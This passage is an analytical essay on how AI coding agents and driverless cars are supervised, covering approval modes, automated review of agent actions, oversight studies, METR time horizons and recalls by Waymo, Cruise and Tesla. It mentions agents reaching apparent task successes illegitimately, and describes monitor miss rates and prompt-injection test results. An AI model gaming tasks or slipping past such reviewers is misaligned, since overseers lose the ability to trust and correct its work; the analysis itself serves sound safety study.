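He also pointed out that language models have uneven abilities, which he called "jagged intelligence". A model that could solve hard mathematics problems might still fail to identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9, and users couldn't easily predict such failures. This unpredictability is an argument for the broad path, because a company that doesn't know which tasks are easy for a model can't restrict its product to them. But it also makes supervision harder, since users don't know which results to check carefully.

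Karpathy's solution was an "autonomy slider", which lets the user decide how much work to hand over each time. In the code editor Cursor, for example, a programmer can accept a suggested completion, request a particular edit or give a whole task to an agent. Because the AI generates work and a person verifies it, Karpathy wanted designers to make verification fast and to keep the AI "on a tight leash", so that it doesn't produce results too large to check easily.

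His Waymo story shows that a good demonstration doesn't prove a system is ready, but not that partial autonomy is the best response, since Google faced the same gap between demonstration and readiness and chose to remove the supervisor and restrict the domain. Keeping an agent on a tight leash also limits it more than it used to. In 2025 an agent might have worked for a few minutes before someone looked at the result, but some now work through the night.

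### Domains and checks in current products

Coding agents have a broad domain, and their users can choose how the agents are supervised. In Anthropic's Claude Code, users can approve actions one at a time, leave approval to automated review (auto mode) or bypass the checks. OpenAI's Codex has "Auto-review" and "Full Access" modes. General assistants that act in browsers and other apps have an even broader domain, because they also deal with web pages, messages and accounts.

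Customer-service agents usually have a narrow domain. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) found that developers place especially tight restrictions on agents that serve people outside the company. Such an agent might search only preselected documents, follow a fixed sequence of actions and wait for a person's approval at critical steps. If the company removes the approval requirement and lets the agent close ordinary cases on its own, the company is pursuing full autonomy in a narrow domain.

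| Product | Domain | Who checks actions first | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with permission prompts | Broad | User | User |
| Claude Code with automated review | Broad | AI model | User |
| Codex in Auto-review mode | Broad | AI model | User |
| Codex in Full Access mode | Broad | Nobody | User |
| Claude apps with automated review | Broad | AI model | User |
| Typical business agent in 2025 | Narrow | Employee, usually within 10 steps | Employee |
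| Customer-service agent that closes cases alone | Narrow | Nobody, though permissions limit its tools | Customer, or staff who look at a sample |

An agent that closes cases on its own is usually judged by the share it resolves, but "resolved" can mean several things. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations. In 300 the customer confirms that the problem is solved, in 400 the customer stops replying, and in 300 the customer asks for a person. The agent has resolved 30% of cases if the company counts only confirmations, and 70% if it also counts silence. If a quarter of the silent customers gave up, the true figure is 60%, and a company that counts silence has counted 100 failures as successes. Nobody will correct those failures unless the customers return, so a buyer comparing two agents needs to know how each one's resolutions are counted.

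Users may not know what kind of supervision a product expects from them. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that even the leading companies describe agents differently. OpenAI's definition emphasizes that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasizes that the model directs its own process. The paper also cites research in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over, and others hesitated to give an instruction because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go.

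### How people supervised Claude in early 2026

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how much people supervise AI agents, using two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) from agents that other companies had built on Claude. This sample covered many kinds of work, but Anthropic couldn't connect the calls into complete tasks. The second came from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions but saw mostly programming.

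In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, which means the agent never had to ask permission. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

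Anthropic's interpretation is that people change strategy: they stop approving every action and instead watch the work and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but a higher interruption rate doesn't show that people catch more errors. Someone who approves each action can correct the agent at the approval prompt, so they have less need to interrupt it. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. Not every interruption is about safety, either. In 32% of them, people gave missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

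Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, so the user was probably still nearby when the agent finished. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, without jumping when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that the growth came partly from users becoming more trusting or ambitious. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

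In the sample of tool calls, a person appeared to have some involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of calls for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks take more steps, so approving each step is less practical.

The agent partly made up for this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of these stops. Relying on the agent to ask has the same weakness as Waymo's remote assistance, because an agent that is confident but wrong won't ask.

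Of the sampled tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent would take one every 125 calls, and a long task can involve more calls than that. A reversible action can also do lasting harm if nobody notices it in time.

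Claude classified the tool calls, and Anthropic couldn't read most of them for privacy reasons. When staff checked the method, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. A person could also be involved in a conversation without examining a particular action. However, a customer's staff may have reviewed the work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

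The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests. The results cover only one company's models, at a time when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Auto-approval may have risen partly because people took time to find the setting.

### Business agents in 2025

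Anthropic's study tracks what agents do but reveals little about how companies design them. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues studied these design choices by interviewing 20 teams and surveying 306 people who build agents. They then focused on 86 survey responses about systems already in production or pilot use.

These agents had far less freedom than the word "agent" suggests. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used structured workflows, in which developers set the order of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that helped clinicians obtain insurance approval always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. It could decide how to carry out each part but couldn't change the goal.

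The one team that let an agent explore without a fixed workflow kept it in an isolated environment and rigorously tested its output before using it. Another team's agent investigated faults in live systems but could only read data and write reports for engineers. Companies also tended to start with their own employees, who were the main users of 52% of the systems, because mistakes had milder consequences and experts were close by.

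Most of these companies had therefore chosen a narrow domain and kept the supervisor. This is the most cautious of the four combinations described earlier, and for driverless taxis it was often an early stage. Pan and colleagues think human supervision of agents might last as a deliberate design choice, because many tasks have no quick automatic test. Developers can run a program to see if it works, but the insurance agent's developers might learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval was delayed or money was lost.

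Many respondents skipped questions, so some of the percentages come from small groups. The most quoted figure, that 74% of the systems relied on people to check outputs, comes from only 31 answers, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. Respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks. The teams also used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are several generations old, so these numbers are from 2025 and may understate how much companies let agents do now.

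### The spread of automated review

By mid-2026 many Claude Code users had reduced or removed manual approval. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval prompt. Most of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, so the practical alternative to automated review was often no review.

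Anthropic introduced automated review of Claude Code's actions in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers. *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a middle path between approving every action by hand and skipping the checks. A second model examines each tool call before it runs and blocks those that look destructive, such as mass deletions or leaks of private data, and the agent then has to find another way. Anthropic warned that the reviewer could let risky actions through when the user's intent was unclear or it had too little context about the surroundings, and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments.

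On August 14, automated review became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans. Large organizations initially had to opt in. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The reviewer should never approve some actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination. This rule resembles a permission, but it is weaker than one built into a tool because the reviewer has to recognize the action.

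Anthropic's controlled experiment with 1,053 testers supported the change. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a safety company, to test the reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, and Apollo then retested it, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the reviewer may miss a different share of the mistakes an agent makes in ordinary work.

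On October 22, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans. The safety results it published in August apply only to Claude Code, where the reviewer can check facts such as whether a code repository is public. When an assistant books travel or answers email, the risks depend more on what the user would have wanted. The reviewer may handle these actions well, but the August results don't cover them.

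OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes a shift from short exchanges with a chatbot to tasks that an agent carries out for minutes or hours. Codex's Auto-review mode suits these longer tasks because the user doesn't have to stay and answer prompts.

The only direct comparison of the two products is a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using July 2026 versions of both products.

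| Product and mode | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, automated review | 0% |
| Claude Code, checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

Anthropic's models resisted almost every attack even without its automated review, so this test shows little about how well the review works, although Anthropic presents the result as a success for it. The Codex results are more useful for judging automated review. With the same OpenAI model, Auto-review cut successful attacks by about 69%, but about one attack in 17 still succeeded.

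Anthropic paid for the test, and the testers used their own connection to the browser, so neither company's built-in browser protections were active. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and both companies now have newer models, so the ranking of the two products may have changed.

### Why higher reliability means shorter tasks

Automated review can stop a dangerous action, but it can't make the agent good at its task. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures this ability as a time horizon, using a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each task takes. It then fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the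 agent succeeds half the time. It measures how difficult the work is for a person, not how long the agent runs.

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that this horizon had reached up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

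But few companies would let an agent work alone if half of its results were wrong. A longer task gives the agent more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from, so a company that requires a higher success rate has to assign shorter tasks. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its 80% horizon as only 25 minutes.

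The shape of METR's curve makes it possible to estimate what happens at higher rates. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance *p* of completing a task of length *t* follows

**ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × ln(h / t)**

where *b* describes how steeply success falls with length. GPT-5's two horizons give a *b* of about 0.81. The table uses this value to extend the curve to 95% and 99%, and applies the same shape to a model with a 27-hour horizon.

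| Required success rate | GPT-5 (2025) | Model with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes (measured) | 27 hours (measured) |
| 80% | 25 minutes (measured) | about 5 hours |
| 95% | about 4 minutes | about 45 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | about 6 minutes |

On this estimate, raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% makes the longest suitable task about 280 times shorter. The horizon would have to double about eight times to make up for this. If it kept doubling at the current pace and the curve kept its shape, the best models would reach 99% success in roughly two and a half years on tasks they complete half the time today.

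The 99% figures are rough. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, which supports using the same shape of success curve for newer models.

The 50% figures are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours in METR's earlier set because the agent had not done the work legitimately.

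Some tasks are much harder for GPT-5 than others of the same length. This lowers its 80% horizon to 25 minutes, from the roughly 44 it would have been if GPT-5 had been equally likely to fail in every minute of work. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that could identify the tasks in the successful third could assign two-hour tasks with high reliability. This is the reasoning behind the narrow path, but as Karpathy described, it is hard to know in advance which tasks those are.

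Figures from inside AI companies suggest that ordinary work is harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' own data with an extrapolation from benchmark scores. Its ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the extrapolation gives almost 27 hours. The gap looks especially wide because that extrapolation is much higher than the five hours in the table, but even five hours is about 25 times OpenAI's figure. Real tasks are less clearly specified than test tasks, and some may have been impossible for anyone.

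At OpenAI, agents' success also depended on the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents there completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on the training of new models but failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

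A failed task isn't necessarily harmful. If an agent writes a program that doesn't work and someone notices before using it, the company loses only some time and the money spent on computing. An agent that succeeds half the time can therefore be very useful when its work is easy to check.

### Reviewing finished work instead of each step

Some companies now organize coding work around this possibility. The user gives an agent a broad task and may approve its plan. Automated review checks the agent's actions while it works, and a person reviews the finished result. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes this practice at Nuro, which develops driverless cars. An engineer there started an agent at 10 p.m., and by 5 a.m. it had produced three pull requests (proposed code changes). The agent was trying to improve a measurable score, so it could tell whether each experiment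 had helped.

Anthropic chose these customers as examples, so they are probably favorable cases. But Anthropic also reports that, across all use of Claude Code, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions with automated review than it did under the old default.

This arrangement differs from both strategies for cars. The agent works in a broad domain, as a partially autonomous car does, but nobody has to watch it or react within seconds. It isn't fully autonomous either, because its work doesn't affect customers until a person accepts it. Cars can't use this design because driving takes effect as it happens, so nobody can review a turn before the car makes it.

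It is harder to establish whether people can keep up with the results. One way is to measure the share of pull requests that a firm later reverts, or undoes. If its developers used AI to produce twice as many pull requests and that share stayed the same, it would be an encouraging sign, because accepting much worse code under pressure should make reversals more common.

But the share of reversals is an incomplete measure of quality. If the number of changes doubles and the share stays the same, the number of reversals doubles too. Developers also revert a change only when they notice a fault, and they may fix some faults with a further change instead. A security weakness could remain in the code for years without appearing in this figure. Good results in software also might not carry over to other fields because, as Anthropic notes, code is unusually easy to test and compare before release.

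Counting reversals also can't show whether reviewing results is as safe as approving steps, because reversals measure only faults in the finished code. If an agent deletes a database or leaks a password while producing a perfect pull request, someone reviewing it will see nothing wrong. Reviewing results can replace approving steps only for harm confined to the result. Preventing other harm depends on automated review and permissions.

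Longer tasks increase this dependence. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous (an invented figure) and that automated review misses 11% of those, about the rate in Anthropic's controlled study. The chance that a dangerous action gets through is about 1 in 450 in a session of 200 actions and about 1 in 45 in an overnight session of 2,000. To keep each session equally safe, a company that lets its agents run ten times longer needs a reviewer whose miss rate is a tenth as high, or an agent that attempts fewer dangerous actions.

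People also have to stay more involved in long tasks than the overnight examples suggest. In over half of the successful agent runs at OpenAI that lasted four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who run several agents at once while people still set the priorities and judge the results. A person running several agents supervises more work than before but sees less of each task.

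This is a third design for coding, and it is promising mainly because developers can test the code before they accept it. It is less clearly a third design for a general assistant. An email or a payment takes effect at once, so the user can review it only before the agent acts. If automated review approves the action instead, no person supervises it, and the assistant is operating alone in a broad domain, which no company yet allows a car to do.

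The companies Vorwerck interviewed have noticed this difference. The Nuro engineer uses automated review for all his coding but personally checks the agent's comments on other people's code before they go out. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set automated review not to approve Slack messages or emails. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto approves each step by hand when the agent works on production infrastructure. All three give the agent a broad range of tasks but keep a person in charge of the actions that would be hardest to undo.

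## Correcting failures in cars

The harm formula counts each failure once. But the same failure can happen again, in the same car or in thousands of others, so the total harm also depends on how well a company corrects it. Correction has five steps: noticing the failure, stopping it, undoing the harm, finding the cause, and preventing a repeat in every vehicle with the same fault.

Supervised driving is most promising in the early steps of correcting a failure. The person at the wheel can notice an error and stop it within a second or two, often before it causes any harm. But a driver who grabs the wheel doesn't have to tell anyone why, so the company may never learn what went wrong.

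A fleet operator should be best able to correct a failure after it happens, because it owns the cars, keeps their recordings, and can ground or update all of them. But nobody aboard can intervene, and because the cars run the same software, one fault can affect the whole fleet. The cars Tesla sells also share software, so a fault there is just as widespread, but each car has its own driver, and some drivers will catch an error that others miss.

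Most of the public evidence comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. A company that finds a safety defect must file a recall report with NHTSA, although a software "recall" is usually an over-the-air update. The companies write these reports, so the dates and causes in them are the companies' own accounts. NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative. It starts with a preliminary evaluation, which it may upgrade to an engineering analysis. If it doubts that a recall worked, it can open a recall query. Opening an investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found fault.

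### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the fall of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September, Waymo widely released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, so the car moved.

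The first known case was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Waymo's monitoring detected this, but the company only later recognized it as the first of a series. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites a media report that, on the same day, a Waymo in Atlanta passed close to students getting off a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. It thought earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

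Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while studying why such events had become more common. On October 30 the company decided not to wait for its next regular release, and between November 5 and November 17 it updated all 3,067 affected cars. It finished eight weeks after the first known case, and the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in that time. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It filed the recall in December, after it had updated every car.

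But Waymo cars continued to pass school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on January 12. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent its remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan incorrectly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

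The November update could not have prevented this, because it addressed cars misjudging whether they were in the way, and here a person had misread the scene. The same failure can have several causes, so it can happen again after a company fixes the one it found.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into school bus safety violations, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had documented another six. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA kept its total number of incidents confidential, and that Waymo said it had received no citations since March.

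The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while schools were in session for about nine of the months between the fix and the query. Suppose there were 12 incidents before the fix and 18 after it (invented figures). Then 60% came afterward, but the monthly rate fell from six to two. The true rate could also have stayed the same or risen, and outsiders can't tell which without the confidential total. The incidents after the fix do show that it was incomplete.

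### Stalled cars and blocked streets

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo taxis stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. Anyone on the street could see the failure without a monitoring system.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but they sent so many requests at once that the responses were delayed. Waymo paused its service that evening. It then began a fleet-wide update that gives cars information about local power outages, so that they can cross with fewer requests.

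This was a sensible fix for dark traffic lights, but it didn't address the more general problem of too many cars needing help at once, which happened again in the Presidio on July 4.

Federal regulators also made a demand in July 2026 about driverless cars that block emergency vehicles. Operators can easily overlook these failures because there is no collision, and the car's recordings may show only that it was standing still, which is often safe. The fire crew is likely to notice first, and towing the car doesn't recover the time they lost.

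### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise was a subsidiary of General Motors and Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi with nobody inside. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

In its recall report, Cruise blamed the software that classifies collisions. The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which the car was designed to pull over out of traffic. This fallback made the injury worse. A human driver would probably have realized that somebody was under the car, or at least got out to look before moving it.

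Cruise had video of the whole event within hours. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the company had not initially shown the department the footage of the dragging, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars, and estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine over its incomplete reports.

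No Cruise taxi repeated the failure, but this is little evidence that the update worked, because the company never resumed driverless service and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024. Cruise could find the cause quickly because it had recorded everything, but the records were useless to regulators while Cruise withheld part of them. With full autonomy in a narrow domain, there is usually no driver who can give an independent account, so outsiders depend heavily on the operator's honesty.

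### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot was a simpler supervised system than Full Self-Driving, intended mainly for highways. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021, after 11 crashes since January 2018 involving Teslas at emergency scenes, including some with police cars and fire engines.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) summarizes the agency's review of 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard, so the driver's supervision failed as well as the software.

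According to the same document, Tesla mostly received crash data only when an airbag or a similar device had fired, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police. The car also needed a working antenna and a phone signal after the impact. A company on the broad path may therefore have millions of cars on the road and still not learn about most of their minor crashes.

Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but filed a recall on December 12, 2023, for all cars with Autopilot. It conceded that the system's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The recall's software update made warnings more prominent and added checks on drivers' attention, especially away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would temporarily lose access to automated steering.

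The update reached nearly everyone. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars as remedied by January 2026, which is 98.8%.

It is much less clear whether the update worked. In April 2024, four months after the recall, NHTSA opened a recall query because of crashes in cars that already had the update and the results of its own early tests. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Soon afterward, NHTSA told Tesla that it had identified 20 crashes in updated cars. That count doesn't show whether the update helped, because nobody knows how many crashes there would have been without it. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

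Waymo's engineers could change the faulty software, while Tesla was trying to change the behavior of two million drivers and could influence them only through warnings and lockouts. In the month-long studies of supervised driving, people learned to answer the reminders but kept looking away, which suggests why this is hard.

### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

By March 2026, NHTSA had three open investigations of Full Self-Driving, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The most advanced one concerns poor visibility. Tesla's software relies on cameras, so it has to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs them and warn the driver. NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 over four crashes. By the time NHTSA (2026) upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, the agency had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. In crashes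 it reviewed, the warning came just before the impact or not at all. Tesla had worked on an update, but it was unclear which cars had received it.

Poor visibility is especially bad for supervised driving because fog and glare affect the driver's eyes as well as the cameras. The driver therefore has the most trouble seeing a danger when the software is most likely to miss it.

A second investigation, which NHTSA opened in October 2025, covers traffic violations. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), NHTSA had by then received 58 reports of cars running red lights, changing into oncoming lanes and making similar errors. Fourteen of the reports involved crashes, and 23 people were injured. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that Tesla had neither fixed such problems nor acknowledged them. If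 they are right, correction failed after drivers had noticed and reported the errors.

Other cases have ended in Tesla's favor. In April 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation of a feature that lets owners summon a parked car with a phone. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports about 100 crashes, none with injuries, among nearly 2.6 million vehicles. In July, after more than four years, the agency also closed an investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little danger to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

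It can be hard to find the cause of a crash when a person and a computer share the driving. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 ran into a house in Texas and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that an automated driving system had been on, according to *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (TechSpot, 2026). The next month, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reported an override in what was probably the same crash. Both accounts can be true, since a driver can switch the system on and then override it by pressing a pedal. Investigators still have to work out whether the override was the original mistake or a bad response to something the car did.

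### The five steps compared

| Failure | First report | Fix | Reach of the fix | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo passes school buses | Waymo's monitoring and a media report, September 2025 | Software update, November 2025 | All 3,067 cars within 12 days | More incidents, at least one with a different cause |
| Waymo stalls in a power outage | People on the street, December 2025 | Pause in service, then software update | Whole fleet | Similar jam with a different trigger, July 2026 |
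| Cruise drags a pedestrian | Cruise's own video, October 2023 | Grounding, then software update | All 950 cars | Driverless service never resumed |
| Autopilot drivers stop watching | Crashes from January 2018 on | More warnings and checks, December 2023 | 98.8% of 2.03 million cars by January 2026 | Crashes in updated cars; recall query in April 2024 |
| Full Self-Driving misjudges poor visibility | Four crashes, investigated from October 2024 | Update, status unclear in March 2026 | Unclear | Nine known crashes by March 2026 |

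Fleet operators noticed failures faster, though not always by themselves. Buses in Austin carry cameras that film every vehicle that passes them, and the resulting citations gave Waymo and NHTSA a record independent of Waymo. Few other driving errors are recorded this way. Errors by Tesla's driverless taxis are also hard to detect. In October 2026, NHTSA began to consider a petition that accuses the taxis of speeding in school zones, and the only evidence in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) is three videos from social media.

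Stopping errors should be the broad path's main strength, but regulators' files don't include the 	errors that drivers stop. A driver who brakes in time leaves no crash to report, so NHTSA's 211 frontal crashes include only errors that drivers failed to stop. The crashes show that supervision fails often enough to matter, but the failure rate can't be calculated without a count of successful interventions. On the narrow path, no driver is supervising, so the miss rate is 1.

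Neither strategy can undo much of the harm a car causes. A company can tow a stranded taxi or pay for a dented door, but it can't reverse an injury. Nearly all the benefit of correction therefore has to come from stopping an error early or preventing the next one.

Waymo traced the school-bus failure to one software release in about a month. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot failures lasted more than two years before the recall, partly because the cause lay in how people behaved when using the system. But this comparison favors Waymo, because a sudden change after a new release is easier to trace than a weakness that was there from the beginning.

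Both companies can send an update to almost all their cars, so they differ little in how widely a fix reaches. Waymo needed 12 days and didn't have to ask any owners. The larger difference is that a corrected program behaves the same way in every car that runs it, while a new warning has to change what drivers do and works only on those who heed it.

### Why raw counts mislead

The incident totals in these files can't be compared directly because the companies don't report the same things. Under a federal order from 2021, operators of driverless cars, such as Waymo, must report even crashes with modest property damage, like a scraped bumper. Companies with supervised systems, such as Tesla, must report mainly serious crashes, including those with a death, an airbag deployment or someone taken to a hospital, and only if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact.

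The companies also differ in how promptly they report. NHTSA records that when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, Waymo told the agency the same day and filed its formal report five days later. In August 2025, the agency opened an inquiry into Tesla reports that arrived months after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delay to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

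Exposure differs even more. Tesla's customers have driven many times as far as Waymo's taxis, and on different roads. Human drivers have far more exposure than either. According to School Bus Fleet, Austin's schools reported thousands of illegal passes in one school year, and officials attributed the vast majority to human drivers. Waymo accounted for only 19, but its cars are also a tiny share of Austin's traffic. Comparing Waymo with human drivers would require knowing how often each met a stopped bus.

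A recall count is a poor measure of danger. Waymo recalled its software over how its cars behaved around school buses, although nobody had been hurt, and a company that looks harder for faults will file more recalls. Someone comparing the two strategies would learn more from how long each failure lasted and whether it came back.

### Shrinking the domain as a repair

A fleet operator can also shrink the domain. Waymo did this in May 2026 when it stopped driving on freeways, its second attempt to keep its cars out of construction zones. It also shrank the domain in response to flooded roads.

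In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times. Waymo describes what followed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company restricted freeway driving until it had better information about closures and a better response to them. Then on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found the underlying causes. The cars had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began releasing new software on June 16 and returning to freeways on June 25.

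Waymo lifted the first restriction too early. It had dealt with closures it could learn about in advance, but the next failure involved a closure the cars had to recognize on the road. Taking cars off the freeway gives engineers time to fix a fault, but the company still has to judge when the fault is gone, and it loses customers every day the cars stay off.

The second case was flooding. On April 20, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected the water, slowed down and drove in. The water swept it into a creek. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed the maps and tightened the weather rules for all 3,791 vehicles the same day, to keep them off fast roads that were likely to flood. NHTSA's letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), treated these changes as an interim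 remedy and required a description of the final one.

One month later, on May 20, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and another empty Waymo drove into a flooded road and got stuck. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the company then suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio had already been suspended since late April. A passenger told AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper, that her taxi got stuck in water three times during one trip. The first time, it was pulling over for safety and drove into a flooded church parking lot.

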